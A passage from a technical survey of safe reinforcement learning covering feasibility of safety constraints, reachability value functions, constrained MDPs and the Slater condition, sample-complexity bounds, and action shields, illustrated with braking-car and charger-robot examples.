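Suppose the braking car's planner checks only the next second. From 30 metres at 20 m/s, full braking uses 17.5 metres in that second, so the planner finds an acceptable plan and the state is initially feasible. One second later the car is 12.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s and no plan works, so the original state was not endlessly feasible. With a four-second horizon, every initially feasible state with a speed up to 20 m/s would also be endlessly feasible, since the car can always stop within that time. In the paper's emergency-braking task, a planner with a five-step horizon and no condition on its final state also looks too few steps ahead, and by step four a violation is unavoidable. Requiring $V_h^* \le 0$ at the next step also ensures endless feasibility, because this condition covers all later steps.

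### Online experiments

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses separate networks for safety and reward. A safety critic estimates the worst future violation after each action, using the discounted update. A filter network then changes the task policy's proposed action only as much as needed to bring the critic's estimate below zero. If no action can do this, the filter's loss favours the one with the smallest predicted peak violation. The task policy learns from reward alone, but it trains with the filter in place, so it adapts to the corrections.

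The simplest test of FAITH is a braking problem. The position must stay between $-1$ and 1, the acceleration is at most 1 in either direction, and the reward is highest outside the position limits, at $-2$ and 2. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were infeasible, close to the one in twelve that the stopping-distance formula predicts. From the feasible starts, FAITH never violated the constraint, and its return of $-220.6$ was close to the analytically optimal controller's $-219.4$. From the infeasible starts, its mean peak violation of 0.15 matched the optimum.

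These results depended on the weight on safety in the filter's loss. With half the original weight, the safety rate was still 99.99%, but with a quarter, it was 0.01%. A designer who doesn't know the feasible set in advance could easily mistake such a failure for an infeasible task.

The harder test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of protected areas. Nobody knows the true feasible set for this task.

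| Task and controller | Safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking, best barrier filter at equal safety | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| Pushed at the start, no filter | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Pushed at the start, safest barrier filter | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Pushed at the start, FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, every start is feasible because the robot can stand still, and FAITH clearly achieves a higher return than the barrier filter. In the push task, its lead in safety is 38 episodes out of 4,096, which could be due to chance. Its return there is much lower, because the robot stays safe by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected area. The 14.55% of episodes that ended in a violation may have been infeasible, or the policy may have failed, and the experiment can't distinguish between the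 two. Zhang and colleagues sensibly don't call these episodes infeasible.

A drone flying straight at a post can safely swerve left or right, but the average of those two actions causes a collision. Policies that output a single bell-shaped distribution over actions tend to settle on one side or spread across the middle. Li and colleagues address this with Safe Score Matching, which uses a diffusion policy that generates an action by gradually removing noise and can represent both sides. In feasible states, it favours higher-reward actions among those the safety critic rates as safe. In infeasible states, it favours actions with a smaller predicted violation. On drone and fixed-wing tasks, Li and colleagues report the best or nearly the best task performance, with few infeasible states mistaken for safe ones.

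### Experiments on recorded data

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, so training causes no new crashes. Wang and Zhang tested their offline method on a problem whose correct answer can be computed on a grid. A car moves at constant speed 1, turns at a rate of at most 1, and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. The method learned from 200,000 recorded transitions. They compared it with FISOR, an earlier offline method that uses the discounted update, and with FVI, which implements the sign-preserving operator using known dynamics. The scores come from 60,000 test states and three training runs.

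| Method | Infeasible states counted as safe | Feasible states counted as unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set recursion | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Wang and Zhang emphasise that the set recursion has the best overall overlap with the true set, 99.3% against 94.5% for FISOR. But of the methods compared, it most often labels unsafe states as safe, while FISOR never does. Which method is better depends on whether a designer is more concerned about crashes or about unnecessary caution.

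FISOR's caution is more likely to come from how it finds the best action than from discounting alone. It never tries actions outside the recorded data, and it replaces the minimum over actions with a lower expectile, a statistic between the average and the minimum. This makes the predicted violation too high. The caution has been linked to FISOR's discounted threshold, but discounting alone can't explain it because discounting makes states look safer than they are.

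Wang and Zhang report that the set recursion kept the average cost under the limit on every one of 17 standard robot and driving tasks, and Keswani and colleagues report the same for their method on the same benchmark suite. This is weaker evidence about feasible sets than it may seem, because the limit in Wang and Zhang's tests allows an average cost of 10 per episode. The set recursion averaged about 0.4 on one group of tasks and 0.3 on the other, which is far below the limit but not zero. With 60 episodes per task, even a record of no violations would be consistent with a violation rate of one episode in 20.

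The methods also differ in what they do once safety is lost. Wang and Zhang's policy picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. Keswani and colleagues train the policy to lower the predicted violation, but their two-valued constraint doesn't measure how bad a violation is. In an infeasible state, every action has the same exact value of 25, and only the discount favours a later violation over an earlier one. This does no harm in the braking car example, because braking both delays the crash and makes it less severe. But if a driver could either clip a kerb now or hit a lorry in five seconds, the method would favour hitting the lorry.

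### Reaching a goal and following a formula

Safety is only one kind of task. To cover others, researchers give every run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula with some margin. This reverses the sign used so far, so the best score for G *safe* is $-V_h^*$. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. The score for reaching a goal while avoiding danger on the way combines them:

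$$\max_{t \ge 0}\ \min\Big\{ g(s_t),\ \min_{k \le t} -h(s_k) \Big\},$$

where $g$ is positive in the goal. The best achievable score is the reach-avoid value, and its sign shows whether the task is feasible.

The formula requires safety only until the agent reaches the goal. If the car's goal is to get within five metres of the wall, then $g = 5 - d$. From 30 metres at 20 m/s the reach-avoid value is $+2.5$, so the task is feasible, even though the car crashes after reaching the goal. A designer who wants the car never to crash has to specify F *goal* ∧ G *safe*.

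*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) combines five standard tasks of this kind into one. The agent must either reach a target by a deadline or be in a given set at the deadline, and must respect a constraint until then. This lets a designer chain tasks exactly. If a robot must stay in a corridor until noon and then begin a second job, the designer computes the value of the second job at noon, then uses it as the score for being in each place at the deadline. The computed values also assume the worst possible disturbance. If the road could reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s² at any moment, the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 50 metres, so the start at 45 metres is no longer feasible.

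Correct values don't guarantee a correct policy, as the charger robot's "wait" action showed. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an even smaller example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can move to either state at each step and must eventually reach 1. Both actions always have the best possible value, so an agent choosing by value may stay in state 0 forever.

To fix this, So and colleagues add a timer. The policy computes the shortest time in which the best score is still achievable, sets the timer to it, and picks the best action for the task with that deadline. In the example the deadline is one step away, so the policy has to move. They build optimal policies this way for a large family of formulas, including chains of "until" and tasks of the form G (*a* U *b*). The charger task belongs to this family, because G F *charger* ∧ G ¬*pit* is equivalent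 to G (¬*pit* U (*charger* ∧ ¬*pit*)). But their theory assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover a route that drops the robot into the pit one time in ten.

### How much a learned safe set proves

If the error in a learned safety value were never more than 3 metres, the designer could accept only car states with a learned value of $-3$ or less, and every accepted state would be feasible. Zhang and colleagues include such a margin in their filter. But the error is hard to know. A test on random states gives an average over those states, while a policy trained to maximize reward often visits the boundary of the feasible set, because the reward is often there. In the two-wall experiment, FAITH's policy got its high return by driving up to that boundary and braking there. An estimate that is wrong on 0.4% of random states could be wrong on far more of the states such a policy visits.

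Random dynamics cause a separate error. Most of these methods assume that an action always has the same result, and they fit the critic by squared error, which makes it learn an average. Suppose the car at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop on nine days in ten and 60 metres on the tenth, when the road is icy. From 50 metres, the safety value is $-10$ on a normal day and $+10$ on an icy one. The critic learns the average, $-8$, which indicates a comfortable margin even though one drive in ten from that state ends in a crash. Requiring safety with probability one fixes this but can leave almost no safe states. Any chance of complete brake failure rules out every state in which the car needs its brakes, much like the charger robot's one-in-a-million pit. The designer then has to set a probability threshold or a bound on the disturbance.

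Gaps in recorded data can cause errors in either direction. If the recordings contain no hard braking, a learner that trusts only recorded actions will classify the car's state at 45 metres and 20 m/s as infeasible. Wang and Zhang therefore guarantee recovery only of feasible states from which the recorded behaviour stayed safe often enough. If such a method classifies a state as infeasible, the data show no safe continuation, but a safe policy may still exist.

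If the recordings contain no violations, the learner makes the opposite, more dangerous error. Xue and colleagues describe robot data in which a supervisor stops every run just before a collision. Each recorded state is safe, so a learner classifies all of them as feasible, including the last ones, where only the supervisor prevented a crash. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a deliberately cautious cost function. It then simulates crashes with several learned models of the dynamics and keeps the worst prediction. Xue and colleagues prove that this gives every infeasible state a positive value if violations come within a fixed number of steps, one of the learned models is exactly right at each step, and the discount is high enough. For violations up to 20 steps away and constraint values of $-1$ and $+1$, the proof requires a discount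 above 0.966. They concede that the condition on the models rarely holds in practice.

A set of states can be proven feasible even if the learned values that produced it are wrong. It is enough to check that every state in the set satisfies the constraint and that from every state some action leads back into the set, because the agent can then stay in the set forever. The set $d \ge v^2/10$ passes because one step of full braking lowers both sides by the same amount. The set that the discounted value gives at $\gamma = 0.99$ fails because it contains states from which every path ends in a crash. The check must cover every state in the set, not just a sample, so the computation it requires grows with the dimension of the state space. It also needs a model of the dynamics, so a proof for dry roads does not establish safety on wet ones.

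Passing the check doesn't prove that the states outside a set are infeasible. To prove that, the designer needs a lower bound on the safety value, which the discounted update can verify. If a bounded function nowhere exceeds its discounted update, it lies below the discounted value and therefore below the exact one, so every state where it is positive is infeasible. Suppose that at 20 m/s the first check shows that starts at 42 metres or more are feasible, and the lower bound is positive for all distances below 38 metres. Only starts between 38 and 42 metres are undecided.

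## Limits on expected cost and the Slater condition

A car must never hit a wall, but a designer might let a delivery robot scrape a kerb now and then. To express this, the designer gives each scrape a cost and limits the expected total. The model is then a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a limit $b$. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi \le b, \qquad\text{where}\quad V_c^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

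and $V_r^\pi$ is the same sum for the reward. Some papers instead require a second reward to stay above a threshold, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

Testing whether any policy meets a limit on expected cost is easy if the model is known. But many learning algorithms also require some policy to stay below the limit by a margin, and the size of that margin affects how much data they need.

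### Feasibility as a linear program

A policy's cost depends on its action probabilities in a complicated way, because a change in one state affects how often the agent visits the others. It depends on the visits themselves in a simple way. The occupancy measure

$$q(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected cost is then $\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,q(s,a)$, which is linear in $q$.

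Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use the standard fact that a nonnegative $q$ is the occupancy measure of some policy if and only if, in every state $s$,

$$\sum_a q(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s',a',s)\, q(s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. In words, the visits to a state come from runs that start there and from moves into it. The task is feasible exactly when some $q$ satisfies these equations and the cost limit. A linear program can decide this in polynomial time, and the policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $q(s,a)/\sum_{a'} q(s,a')$. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) adds that the set of occupancy measures is compact, so a feasible problem always has an optimal policy.

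Take a model with a single state and a discount of 0.9. Action A earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, while action B earns nothing and costs 0.2. The flow equation reduces to $q(A) + q(B) = 10$, so the expected reward is $q(A)$ and the expected cost is

$$q(A) + 0.2\,q(B) = 2 + 0.8\,q(A).$$

### The lowest-cost policy

With a single limit, the designer doesn't need the linear program. It is enough to ignore the reward, find the policy with the lowest expected cost, and compare that cost with $b$. This is an ordinary MDP problem with the cost as a negative reward. The difference

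$$\zeta = b - \min_\pi V_c^\pi$$

is the Slater constant, and the Slater condition requires it to be positive. If $\zeta$ is negative, no policy meets the limit. If it is zero, the task is feasible, but only for policies that have the lowest possible cost.

In the one-state model, always playing B has the lowest cost, which is 2, so a limit of 1 is infeasible. A limit of 2 is feasible only if the agent always plays B, and its Slater constant is 0. A limit of 4 has a Slater constant of 2 and allows $q(A)$ to be at most 2.5 out of a total of 10, so the best policy plays A a quarter of the time and earns 2.5.

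For the charger robot, suppose each step in the pit costs 1 and the discount is again 0.9. A fall on the first step costs $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$. The robot can't reduce the probability of that fall below 0.2, but it can avoid all later falls by taking the long way, so its lowest expected cost from i is 1.8. A limit of 1.5 is infeasible, and a limit of 2 has a Slater constant of 0.2.

### Several limits at once

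Testing several limits separately can give a false positive. Suppose in another one-state model, action A uses 1 unit of energy per step and makes no noise, while action B uses no energy and makes 1 unit of noise. At a discount of 0.9, the two totals add up to 10 under any policy. A limit of 4 on energy is feasible, since the agent can always choose B, and so is a limit of 4 on noise, since it can always choose A, but no policy meets both limits.

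The designer therefore has to look for one policy that leaves slack in every constraint. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, define the margin for limits $b_1, \dots, b_m$ as the largest slack that a single policy can have in all of them:

$$\zeta = \max_\pi \min_i \big(b_i - V_{c_i}^\pi\big).$$

This is also a linear program, which maximises a number $z$ subject to $V_{c_i}^\pi + z \le b_i$ for every $i$. In the energy and noise model, limits of 4, 5 and 6 give margins of −1, 0 and 1. Even with limits of 6, the agent has to use both actions, because always playing the same one either uses 10 units of energy or produces 10 units of noise.

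If no policy can meet all the limits, then by the minimax theorem some weighted average of the costs exceeds the same weighted average of the limits under every policy. With equal weights, energy and noise average 5 under every policy, but their limits average only 4, so no policy can meet both. Anyone can check a given set of weights by finding the policy with the lowest weighted cost and comparing that cost with the weighted limit.

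Sometimes the limits are uncertain. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Their algorithm estimates the limits from experience and can use a cautious or an optimistic estimate. Their analysis requires that some policy meet the chosen estimate with room to spare, so a cautious estimate can make a feasible task look infeasible. If the true limit in the first one-state model is 4 but the estimate has a margin of error of 2.5, the cautious limit may be 1.5, which is below the lowest possible cost.

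### The multiplier at three limits

Many CMDP algorithms replace the limit with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on cost. They look for a policy and a multiplier that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; V_r^\pi + \lambda\,(b - V_c^\pi).$$

In each round, a simple version finds the best policy for the reward $r - \lambda c$, then adds $\eta\,(V_c^\pi - b)$ to $\lambda$, keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero. In the one-state model, A is the better action when $\lambda < 1.25$ and B when $\lambda > 1.25$. The table shows the updates with $\eta = 0.1$, starting from $\lambda = 0$.

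| Limit | Slater constant | Optimal multipliers | Values of $\lambda$ in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | condition fails | none | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, and so on without end |
| 2 | 0 | every value from 1.25 up | 0, 0.8, 1.6, then constant |
| 4 | 2 | 1.25 only | 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, then the last four steps repeat |

At a limit of 1, even B exceeds the limit by 1, so the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 in every round and reaches 101.6 after 1,000 rounds. A rising multiplier alone doesn't prove that the task is infeasible, because it also rises while a learner is still searching for a policy that meets the limit. But the algorithm can prove infeasibility if it can compute the inner maximum exactly. If some policy met the limit, the maximum would be at least that policy's reward, which is at least zero here. At $\lambda = 1.8$ the maximum is −1.8, so no policy meets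 the limit.

At a limit of 4, the algorithm keeps switching between two policies. In each cycle it plays A once and B three times, so its average behaviour is optimal, although neither policy is optimal by itself. Fixing the multiplier doesn't help, because at $\lambda = 1.25$ every policy scores the same, and at any other value the best policy always plays A or always plays B. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that a fixed penalty weight turns a CMDP into an ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, while a CMDP may not.

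Algorithms of this kind therefore often return a mixture, which picks one of the policies at random and follows it for the whole run. Ding and colleagues object that averages hide the violations of individual policies, and present two methods whose latest policy converges to an optimal one. Another option is to average the occupancy measures and convert the result into a single policy. Here, that policy would play A with probability 1/4 at every step.

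### What the Slater condition does in proofs

A positive margin limits how high the optimal multiplier can be. Let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier, $V_r^*$ the highest reward within the limit, and $\bar\pi$ the lowest-cost policy. At $\lambda^*$, no policy scores more than $V_r^*$, and the score of $\bar\pi$ is $V_r^{\bar\pi} + \lambda^*\zeta$. Therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V_r^* - V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta}.$$

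At a limit of 4, this gives $(2.5 - 0)/2 = 1.25$, which equals the optimal multiplier. These rewards aren't known in advance, so an algorithm uses the largest possible reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$, in the numerator. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) doubles the result and caps the multiplier at $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$. For a limit of 4, the cap is 10. For a limit of 2.1, it is 200, although the optimal multiplier is still 1.25. The wider the multiplier's allowed range, the more rounds the algorithm needs in the worst case.

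The margin also allows for estimation error. A learner that knows costs only approximately can aim for a stricter limit, $b - \Delta$, so that small errors don't push the true cost above $b$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) shows that the stricter limit is still feasible if $\Delta \le \zeta$. The proof mixes the occupancy measure of the optimal policy with that of a policy that has margin $\zeta$, which gets weight $\Delta/\zeta$. In the one-state model with a limit of 4 and $\Delta = 0.5$, B's occupancy measure gets weight 1/4, which lowers the cost from 4 to 3.5 and the reward from 2.5 to 1.875. If the original limit were 2.1, the same $\Delta$ would make the stricter limit infeasible.

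### Strong duality without the condition

Strong duality means that solving for the multiplier gives the same optimal reward as the original problem. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023), like many papers, correctly states that strong duality holds for CMDPs if the Slater condition does. Finite CMDPs don't need the Slater condition, because they are linear programs, and every feasible linear program with a finite optimum has strong duality. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) makes this point for its own linear programs over occupancy measures, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge it in their appendix.

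With a limit of 2, the Slater constant is 0, yet the multiplier problem still gives the correct optimal reward of 0. However, the optimal multipliers have no upper bound, since every value from 1.25 up is optimal. A Slater constant of zero therefore invalidates proofs that rely on a bounded multiplier or on spare room below the limit, but it doesn't make the task infeasible or the linear program wrong.

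The Slater condition matters more when the problem isn't linear. Some algorithms, including one by Ding and colleagues, add a bonus for randomness to the reward. At a limit of 2, the agent must never play A, but the bonus rises infinitely steeply as the probability of A increases from zero. The agent therefore still plays A with some probability under any finite multiplier on the cost, so no optimal multiplier exists.

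### How much data a small margin costs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the amount of data needed depends on whether the final policy may slightly exceed the cost limit $b$. Under relaxed feasibility, a learner must return a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost is at most $b + \varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, the cost must be at most $b$. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared the two for a learner with a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Liu, Yang and Vaswani later extended the comparison to large models in which $d$ known features determine the rewards, costs and transitions. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extended it to a learner that has to run whole episodes from the start.

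In the table, $n$ is the number of state-action pairs, and $H$ is the length of an episode or, with discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Paper | Unit | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator samples | $nH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $nH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | simulator samples | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
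| Liu, Li and Yang | episodes | $nH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $nH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

In every row, strict feasibility multiplies the bound by $H^2/\zeta^2$. For $H = 10$, that is a factor of 25 when $\zeta = 2$ and 10,000 when $\zeta = 0.1$. The factor comes from the stricter limit, because lowering the limit by $\Delta$ can reduce the reward by up to $H\Delta/\zeta$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner has to keep $\Delta$ below about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$. It then has to estimate costs to that accuracy, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

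Relaxed feasibility avoids the dependence on $\zeta$ because the learner can loosen the limit. Liu, Li and Yang raise it by $\varepsilon/2$, which gives the new problem a margin of at least $\varepsilon/2$ even if the original had none. But finding a policy this way doesn't prove that the original limit is feasible. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a limit of 1.95, a policy that always plays B would pass the relaxed criterion, even though no policy can meet the limit itself.

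Some results that allow violations still depend on the margin. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026), where the learner must also discover the features, bounds both the lost reward and the total violation by a quantity proportional to $1/\zeta$. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) considers transition probabilities that may vary within a known set. Its algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples under the assumption of a margin and $\varepsilon^{-6}$ without that assumption, which is about 100 times as many at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

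To test only whether the limit is feasible, a designer can estimate the lowest cost from samples. Unlike the tests for tasks that last forever, this does not require knowing $p_{\min}$, because a very rare transition barely changes a discounted total. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two, using a number of samples that grows with $1/\zeta^2$. If $\zeta$ is exactly zero, sampling may never show whether the limit is feasible.

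### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Strict feasibility restricts only the policy that the learner returns at the end, so during training the learner may try policies that exceed the limit. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real road the designer may want every episode to stay within the limit, including the first. The Slater condition isn't enough for that, because it guarantees that a safe policy exists but doesn't identify one.

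*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) considers three cases, which differ in what the learner knows at the start. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, the paper's algorithms keep every episode within the limits with high probability. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate the costs cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it must first search for a safe policy, and the total violation during that search has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

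Zuo and Stradi compare several methods for this problem, and the next table shows the most relevant ones. In the table, $d$ is the margin of the starting policy and $T$ is the number of episodes. Regret is the total loss compared with always using the best policy within the limits. The bounds show only the dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\zeta$.

| Method | Needs a known safe policy | Total violation | Regret |
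|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | yes | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d + 1/\min\{d,d^2\}$ |
| DOPE+ (2025) | yes | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d + 1/d^2$ |
| S-OPS (2025), with the 2026 analysis | yes | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/d$ |
| MA-OPS (2026) | yes | 0 | $\sqrt{T}/\zeta + 1/(d\zeta)$ |
| CV-OPS (2025) | no | $1/\zeta^4$ | $\sqrt{T}/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\} + 1/\zeta^4$ |

The algorithms of Vaswani and colleagues and of Liu, Yang and Vaswani don't need a safe starting policy because they learn in a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang say their online method builds on the assumption that a safe policy is known, but the algorithm in their paper takes only the Slater constant as input.

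S-OPS shows why the starting policy's margin matters. Before each episode, it computes a cautious upper estimate $w$ of the cost of the policy it wants to try. If $w$ is above the limit, it runs the safe policy instead with probability

$$\frac{w - b}{w - \beta},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost. Suppose the one-state agent runs ten-step episodes without discounting, so that always playing A costs 10 and always playing B costs 2. With a limit of 4 and a new policy whose cost might be as high as 10, a safe policy with cost 3.9 must run in 98.4% of episodes. If the learner starts with B instead, the figure is 75%, and the learner can try the new policy about 15 times as often.

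MA-OPS therefore spends its first episodes looking for a safer starting policy. Zuo and Stradi prove that it finds one with at least half the largest possible margin without ever exceeding the limits. The search takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/(d\zeta)$, up to logarithmic and other factors. Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\zeta$, so some loss from a poor starting policy is unavoidable, but it doesn't have to grow with $T$.

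For a self-driving car, Li, Shu and colleagues suggest using a cautious rule-based controller as the starting policy. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, train a starting policy in simulation on many versions of a task, then refine it on the real task. They need a single policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin in every version. A separate policy for each version isn't enough, as in the two environments with the goal and trap actions swapped. The guarantee also depends on the real task coming from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

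### Safe on average

Even a method with zero violations in this sense keeps only the expected cost within the limit. When S-OPS runs a new policy in 25% of its episodes, that policy may have a cost of 10 in each of them, because the lower-cost episodes keep the average within the limit. The same is true of a mixture returned after training. With a limit of 4, a mixture of always A and always B has an average cost of exactly 4, but one run in four has a cost of 10.

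Averaging over starting states can also hide violations. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 7/9 and otherwise on the right. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but a safety score of −1, while every step on the right earns 1 on both. The expected discounted safety score must be at least zero. At a discount of 1/4, the only optimal policy moves right from the left with probability one half at each step. Runs that start on the left then have an average safety score of −0.38, and the 1.33 from runs that start on the right offsets this. If the agent always started on the left, the only feasible policy would be to stay there forever.

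Discounting gives little weight to harm that comes late. In the charger example with a limit of 2, the robot can take "short" on one in ten visits to s0 and still have an expected cost of just under 2. If it earns a reward for each charge at the same discount of 0.9, the best policy within the limit is almost exactly this one. The robot falls on 1% of its trips, so it eventually ends up in the pit with probability one.

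The problem remains when each step has its own limit on expected cost, as in the stepwise limits that Li, Shu and colleagues cover. A robot with a 1% chance of a collision at every step meets a stepwise limit of 0.01, but if the collisions are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 steps.

A limit of zero is the exception because, as with the cost value function, only policies that never violate the constraint can meet it. No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so the Slater constant $\zeta$ is at most zero, and the bounds above that divide by $\zeta$ become infinite. For a rule that must hold in every state, the designer needs the feasible set instead.

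## Using the answer: shields and changed tasks

If some policy satisfies the task, the designer can turn the winning region into a shield. The shield blocks every action that might take the agent out of the region, and the agent can learn freely using the remaining actions. If no policy satisfies the task, the designer has to change the task, the environment or the standard of success.

### From the winning region to a shield

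At each state in the winning region, the shield allows an action only if every state it might lead to is also in the region. The charger robot's winning region is s0, s1 and c. At s0, "short" might end in the pit, so the shield blocks it and leaves "long". The only actions at s1 and c stay inside the region, so the shield allows them. With the shield, the robot can't fall into the pit, even in its first minutes of training.

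The designer has to check that the starting state is in the region and that every state in the region has at least one allowed action. The charger robot fails the first check if it starts at i, where its only action ends in the pit with probability 0.2, so there is no absolute shield from i, meaning one that rules out the pit completely. A correctly computed region always passes the second check, because a state without an allowed action can't belong to it, but a region derived from a neural network's safety values may fail.

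The region should be computed from the whole task, not just its safety part. Suppose the building has a storeroom with no pit and no charger, and its door locks behind the robot. A shield for G ¬*pit* alone lets the robot enter, and it can then never charge again. A shield for the full task keeps the robot from entering.

Even that shield can't make the robot charge. If s0 had a "wait" action, the robot could wait there forever without leaving the region. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note the same limitation for goals that an agent must reach, and say that mild assumptions remove it. One such assumption is that the agent always gives every allowed action some minimum positive probability. In a finite winning region, the agent then almost surely makes progress eventually.

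A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a Python library that offers both options. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept one. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The designer decides how to select the replacement, for instance by taking the safest available action or the safe action that the agent values most. A fixed emergency action such as braking is simpler, but it must be safe wherever the shield might use it.

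The shield's model needs only the features that matter for safety. For a Pac-Man game, it can include the player and the ghost and leave out the coins. The designer then writes a function that maps each observation to a state of this smaller model. A mistake in this function is as harmful as a wrong label, because the shield then applies a correct rule to the wrong state.

### A limit on the risk of each action

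At i, the designer has to accept some risk. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. TempestPy computes the risk of an action as

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, m(s')$$

and allows the action if its risk is at most a limit that the user sets.

For the charger robot, $m$ is 1 in the pit, 0.2 at i and 0 elsewhere, so "short" has a risk of 0.1 and a shield with a limit of 0.1 allows it. If the robot survives, it returns to s0, where the shield allows "short" again at the same risk. The probability that the robot has fallen is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, after ten uses of "short" and 99.5% after 50. The risk formula assumes that the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not enforce this.

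At i, "start" has a risk of 0.2, so no action meets the limit of 0.1. TempestPy then falls back on the least risky action, and the robot sets off at twice the permitted risk. This is a sensible default for a robot already in a state where no action meets the limit, but it means a shield can run without errors even when the limit is unachievable. The designer has to compare $m$ at the initial state with the limit separately.

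The library can also compute risk over a fixed number of steps. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code uses 15 steps and a limit of 0.05. With 0.1-second steps, this covers 1.5 seconds, which would be too short for the braking car because the computed risk could be zero when a crash is already unavoidable.

TempestPy also accepts games, in which an opponent picks some or all of the outcomes. If the opponent controls every outcome in the charger example, "short" and "start" both have a risk of 1. The absolute shield at s0 doesn't change, because it already blocks "short". But no policy starting from i can meet a limit below 1, whereas a limit of 0.2 is achievable when the outcomes are left to chance.

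### Carrying a risk budget

To limit the risk of the whole run, the shield has to remember how much risk the robot has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a number $q$ to each state, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit $p$. Whenever the agent chooses an action $a$, it also chooses a budget $\alpha(s')$ for each possible next state, subject to

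$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge m(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition stops the agent from allocating more risk than its budget allows. The second ensures that some policy can stay within each new budget.

Suppose the robot starts at s0 with a budget of 0.1. The pit needs a budget of 1, so "short" uses $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and leaves no budget if the robot survives. The robot may take "short" once and must then take "long" forever, so its total risk is 10% instead of 65%.

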